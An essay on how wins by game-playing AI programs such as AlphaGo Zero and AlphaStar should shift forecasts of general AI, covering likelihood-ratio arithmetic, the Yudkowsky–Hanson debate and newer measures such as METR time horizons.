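This is weak evidence that AlphaStar was on schedule. Five of the respondents had ties to AI Impacts, and people who already know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Korzekwa thinks some may also have brought their forecasts forward in 2016, when DeepMind announced it was working on the game. He says he didn't word the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers.

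DeepMind's own researchers seem to have been unsure of AlphaStar almost until it beat a human expert. On 3 November 2018, someone asked Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, whether people could play against the program that day. He said it was "still a bit early in the research". AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 less than six weeks later.

The survey also included a forecast of future progress, which faulty memory could not distort. Korzekwa asked how long it would take to build a program that saw only the screen, had human speed and reactions, and was very clearly better than the best players. The median answer was two years, which meant early 2021, and the weighted average was a little under four years. AlphaStar never met those conditions, and DeepMind turned to other problems after 2019.

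### Which way the errors lean

A median forecast should be too early about half the time, so one miss is weak evidence of bias. Of the four contest forecasts from 2016, two were too early, one was far too late, and one was about right on a generous reading. Four results are too few to show whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late.

Forecasters who predicted wins too early were usually wrong about games that few well-funded teams were still trying to win. Once AlphaStar had made the news, for example, no company stood to gain much from a StarCraft champion that played only from the screen. A milestone that nobody works on can go unmet for years, however good the methods become, so predicting when a machine will win involves predicting what laboratories will choose to work on.

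The largest errors from expecting progress too late were in mathematics and programming. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters with strong records and subject experts how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The forecasters gave it 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores. Hiroomi Nochide, who doubted language models at AtCoder, and ARC Prize, which predicted how many moves models would need, were also too pessimistic about machines. The analysts who thought Shin Jin-seo might need six stones against KataGo overestimated the machine.

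Since about 2022, the clearest forecasting errors have mostly been dates that were too late, at least for tasks general-purpose models could attempt. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than a list of examples suggests. People repeat forecasts like Coulom's because they turned out wrong, while Bowling's better answer is almost unknown. The errors about the Putnam and the Olympiad are also closer to one mistake than two, because hardly anyone in 2016 or 2022 foresaw how quickly general-purpose models would learn to work through long proofs.

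## How far a contest result should move a forecast of general AI

Predicting when a machine will win at StarCraft is a different problem from using that win to predict general AI, meaning a system that can do almost any intellectual work about as well as a capable person. The likelihood ratio determines how far a win should move the forecast of general AI. It is the probability of the win if general AI is close, divided by the probability of the win if general AI is far off.

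### The arithmetic of an update

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally probable under both hypotheses, as the University of Dundee's *5.6 Updating odds* explains. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 favours the second.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, to short timelines, meaning general AI within ten years. A program then beats the champion of a new game. The forecaster thinks this was 60% likely if timelines are short and 40% likely if they are long, so the win multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. Moving from 25% to 50% would take a win that was three times as likely under short timelines as under long ones.

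The 60% and 40% are judgements that nobody can check against past cases, because there is no record of worlds in which general AI came early or late. Two people can therefore agree on everything that happened in a match and still disagree about what it means for the forecast.

Doubts about the match also lower the ratio. Suppose a program whose decisions weren't good enough would still have won half the time because of its fast reactions and exact data. The probability of a win is then 80% under short timelines (60% plus half of the other 40%) and 70% under long ones (40% plus half of the other 60%). The ratio drops to 1.14, and the forecast rises only to 28%.

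### Wins that people expected

Forecasters often expect a program to win before it does. Suppose they put the probability of short timelines at 25%, and thought the win 95% likely under short timelines and 90% likely under long ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and the win raises their forecast only to 26%. A loss would have moved it much more, to 14%, because a loss was twice as likely under long timelines (10% against 5%).

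This follows from a general rule. Before the match, the average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal the old one:

P(H) = P(H | win) × P(win) + P(H | loss) × P(loss)

In the first example, the program had a 45% chance of winning. A win would have raised the forecast to 33% and a loss would have lowered it to 18%, so the expected forecast after the match was 0.45 × 33% + 0.55 × 18%, or about 25%, the same as before it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes how a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Someone already sure that AI will win the next game should include that in the forecast before the match.

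People who raise their forecasts after every win should also lower them when a predicted win doesn't happen on time. Hardly anyone does, because nobody reports that a machine still hasn't beaten the best StarCraft players using only the screen. The reduction should be more than zero, but it may be small because few teams were trying.

A surprising result doesn't justify a large update on its own. If a win had a 5% chance whether general AI was near or far, it would be surprising but shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

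### Several wins from one method

Five wins are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the forecast from 25% to 72%.

Wins at different games usually aren't independent. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came from one laboratory and shared most of their ideas, so once the first succeeded, the others were likely to succeed whether timelines were short or long. Suppose that after the first win, each further win is 90% likely under short timelines and 85% likely under long ones. Each of the four later wins then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, and all five wins together raise the forecast to 39%.

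Forensic scientists face the same difficulty when a case has several pieces of evidence. *Combining multiple pieces of evidence using a lower bound for the LR* (2018) warns that experts who calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each piece lose information about how the pieces depend on each other. This dependence can be hard to estimate, but zero is plainly a bad estimate for game-playing programs. A win by a different group with a different method deserves more weight than another win by the same group.

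### Games that developers choose

Developers choose which games to attempt, and they usually announce the attempts that worked. Suppose a laboratory tries ten games and issues a press release if it wins at least one. If the chance of winning each game is again 60% under short timelines and 40% under long ones, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one win is 99.99% under short timelines and 99.4% under long ones. The press release should therefore move a 25% forecast of short timelines to 25.1%.

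The full record would be far more useful than the press release, which could be the same whether the agent won six games out of ten or four. Six wins would raise the forecast to 43%, and four would lower it to 13%.

Developers don't simply pick the easiest games. Korzekwa notes that StarCraft II attracted researchers partly because it was hard for AI. A laboratory wants a game hard enough to impress people and easy enough to win within a few years, so its choice reflects what its researchers think is within reach, which is also evidence. The cleanest evidence comes from milestones that outsiders named in advance, like those in the 2016 survey of researchers.

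### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

The best-known argument about general AI based on a game concerns AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been debating the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about "foom", in which one AI system quickly improves itself until it far outstrips everything else. Yudkowsky thought this could take weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to be spread across many systems and companies that traded with each other.

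Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side of that debate, for three reasons. The first was that it became superhuman after three days of self-play, without any of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries. The need for accumulated human knowledge therefore didn't slow AI down in this case.

He also thought that Hanson's view depended on a market in specialized components, which would keep any single laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors, with one network instead of two, and DeepMind had built it alone. Finally, he pointed out that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

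Yudkowsky called this "an element of evidence" and not a proof. He wrote that AlphaGo clearly wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. His own view had not made the result probable, so the result supports it over Hanson's only if Hanson's view made the result even less probable.

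The argument from speed is the weakest of the three, because it leaves out the decades of progress before AlphaGo and DeepMind's extra money and hardware. The comparison of three days with centuries also depends on what is counted. A commenter on the post estimated that humanity had played about 5 trillion games of Go, compared with 5 million for AlphaGo Zero, which would make the program a million times more efficient. By the same estimate, though, it needed over 100 times as many games as a keen player plays in a lifetime. Other commenters objected to counting games at all, since strong players also learn much from solving problems and discussing positions.

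### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for programs like AlphaGo Zero. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists better than anyone can, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that a few of them would be enough to do all the varied work in the economy, where most software consists of complicated combinations of simple parts.

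Hanson was in effect saying that both views made a quick win at Go about equally likely, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. He thought the best evidence would come from systems with broad abilities, because they would show how complex such systems had to be. He also thought that general AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, a view few forecasters would now share.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the method would work well at chess, where simple position counts and deep search are so effective. By December 2017, DeepMind had trained AlphaZero on chess for a day and beaten Stockfish, the leading conventional program. The commenter then calculated that AlphaZero had perhaps 5,000 times as much processing power, which would have been worth around 240 Elo points to Stockfish, so hardware alone could roughly explain the margin. But it couldn't explain how a program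 with no chess knowledge had reached that level in a day. The result shows that the method worked for more than Go, though chess, like Go, has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner.

Later systems provided some evidence for each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI timelines, commented in about 2020 that much of Yudkowsky's argument also applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. One simple type of network with a lot of computing power was beating many specialized programs at tasks it hadn't specifically trained for. A year later, he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else's models, a real lead but nothing like foom.

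*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, treats AlphaGo Zero as some evidence that the right design can do without human knowledge, but notes that GPT-4 and similar models, which were far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written. Google's report on PaLM 2 credited more people with work on the data (18) than with the design of the network. The review gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, mainly because he put more weight on computing power and expected AI designs to become more alike. It concludes that neither man made clear enough predictions about the value of human knowledge to claim a win on that question.

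AlphaGo Zero's success seems to have been weak evidence about when general AI would arrive. It was striking that the system mastered Go without human games, but the systems that later became general took almost the opposite route, learning first from large amounts of human writing.

### The 2019 argument about AlphaStar

A more detailed objection came from a StarCraft fan after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level. *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress* praises the program for making reinforcement learning (RL) work in such a vast game, which required learning useful concepts such as "construct this building" or "stay out of that unit's range". But the essay argues that AlphaStar didn't do much strategy. It carried out a few standard plans extremely well and seldom adapted them to the opponent's play.

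The essay blames a lack of causal reasoning, meaning thoughts like "if I do this, they could do that, so I'd better do something else". AlphaStar's training league used a kind of evolution instead. When one agent began to use a new attack, agents vulnerable to it lost games and were replaced by agents that weren't. This could produce good responses, but only to strategies that appeared in the league.

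A good human Zerg player often has to scout the enemy and choose a plan accordingly. The Zerg agents in AlphaStar's league settled for early rushes, which are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The league's Terran and Protoss agents therefore had little practice against late-game Zerg armies, and human Zerg players could exploit this. In one game, AlphaStar trapped its own units behind its factories. Terran factories can fly, but the program destroyed one instead of lifting it off, then started rebuilding it before the units had got out.

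Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation that a large enough network could learn. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network plays at a professional level without any search, even in positions it has never met, so it can't just be recalling moves. He saw no difference in principle between strategy in Go and in StarCraft. AlphaStar's network had about 80 million weights, and his best guess was that a system competitive with people would need between a trillion and a quadrillion.

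Weeks later, DeepMind published MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plans with it. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. This counts against the idea that planning with a learned model needed an unknown breakthrough, but DeepMind tested MuZero on board games and Atari games, not on StarCraft.

The essay made one failed prediction, that DeepMind had given up on beating the very best players. A newer AlphaStar then won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, though Serral wasn't using his own equipment and another strong player at the same event reportedly beat the program 7–3. The essay's author accepted the mistake but kept the main argument, because the program still left gaps between its buildings. In the game it lost to Serral, it kept producing the same units long after he had built an army that beat them.

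Expert opinion was divided. DeepMind (2019) reported TLO as saying that AlphaStar was very skilled at judging its strategic position and picked exactly the right times to fight or retreat. But professionals didn't copy its most distinctive idea, building extra workers early as insurance against raids. One fan counted about 1,000 games played in a leading Korean league over the next two years and found none in which a player had built extra workers for that reason.

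### Planning agents or easier games

Korzekwa left open whether AlphaStar can plan and weigh priorities or StarCraft needs less of this than people had assumed, and the dispute depends on which is true. If AlphaStar can plan, a win is relevant to general AI because planning is useful almost everywhere, but if StarCraft needs less planning, a win mostly teaches us about StarCraft.

Researchers can't tell from a match score whether a program plans or relies on practised responses, but they could test this by asking professionals to use a sound strategy that never appeared in the training league. A program that plans should find a reasonable answer in the first game, while one that relies on practised responses should keep losing to the strategy. Korzekwa found that outsiders couldn't run this test properly in 2019 because they didn't know which strategies the league's agents had faced.

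Testing AlphaStar on a changed game would also help. If a patch doubled the price of a common unit, professionals would adjust their plans before playing a game. Researchers could give AlphaStar the new price without retraining it and compare how much each side's results fell. They could also weaken the program, for example by fixing its order of construction in advance. If it still beat professionals, winning at StarCraft would require less strategic planning than people had assumed.

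The hardest tests would involve plans that work only when complete. A wall with one gap is almost as bad as no wall, so a program that improves through small rewarded changes has trouble learning to build one. A person can see the purpose of a wall and build all of it on the first attempt.

The evidence is mixed. In the ladder games that Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar sometimes blocked itself into its own base and failed to change tactics that weren't working, which favours the second explanation. Its timing in battles, which impressed TLO, fits the first better. Both explanations can be partly true, and a ratio somewhat above 1 is sensible. Forecasters have to ask the question again for more recent programs, since ARC-AGI-3 tests unfamiliar games directly and AlphaStar's record is weak evidence about models trained in a completely different way.

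### Measures that don't need a champion

Forecasters now have measures that cover more tasks than a contest does and are updated with every major model. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number.

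| Measure | What it samples | Human baseline | Main uncertainty | Current limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert contest | One game on one date | One or a few experts | Few opponents and unequal conditions | After a champion loses, only handicaps can measure the lead |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks with a clear score | Time that skilled people need | Few long tasks, and some human times are estimates | Unreliable above 16 hours |
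| ECI | Published results on many benchmarks | None | Depends on which benchmarks are included | Can't show the distance to human level |

Both measures use the same idea as an Elo rating, with tasks in place of opponents. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The ECI uses a similar curve, based on the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty.

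Forecasters can use a time horizon, unlike a match score, to estimate when agents will be able to complete longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, which is ten months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. Evidence about which rate is right should therefore matter more to a forecaster than another win over a human champion.

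Neither measure comes close to measuring general ability directly. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of tasks that long, and most real jobs lack the clear scoring that METR needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The ECI still has room to rise. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts that model at 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. But the ECI's units are arbitrary, so nobody can say what score a human expert would get.

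### What current forecasts rely on

Contest results play little direct part in the main public forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, rely heavily on METR's time horizon, which they estimate doubles every four to four and a half months. A win at a game would affect such a forecast only if it changed the forecasters' view of the trend or of what remains after it.

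The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for their judgement instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for forecasters with strong records is 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The strict definition requires the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The definition doesn't mention games, although famous wins may well have influenced some answers.

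In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. One of the four conditions for that milestone involves a video game. A single system must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, and must also pass a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam. The limit on practice makes the game a better test of learning than most contests, since AlphaGo or OpenAI Five could never have met a similar limit.

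The conditions of the site's stricter question, about the "first general AI system", don't include a game. The site's users expected that system in October 2032, about 17 years before the median forecast of the institute's experts, even though both groups were forecasting in the same year and after the same contests. Much of the gap comes from who was answering and what they meant by general AI, and no plausible likelihood ratio for a game could close it.
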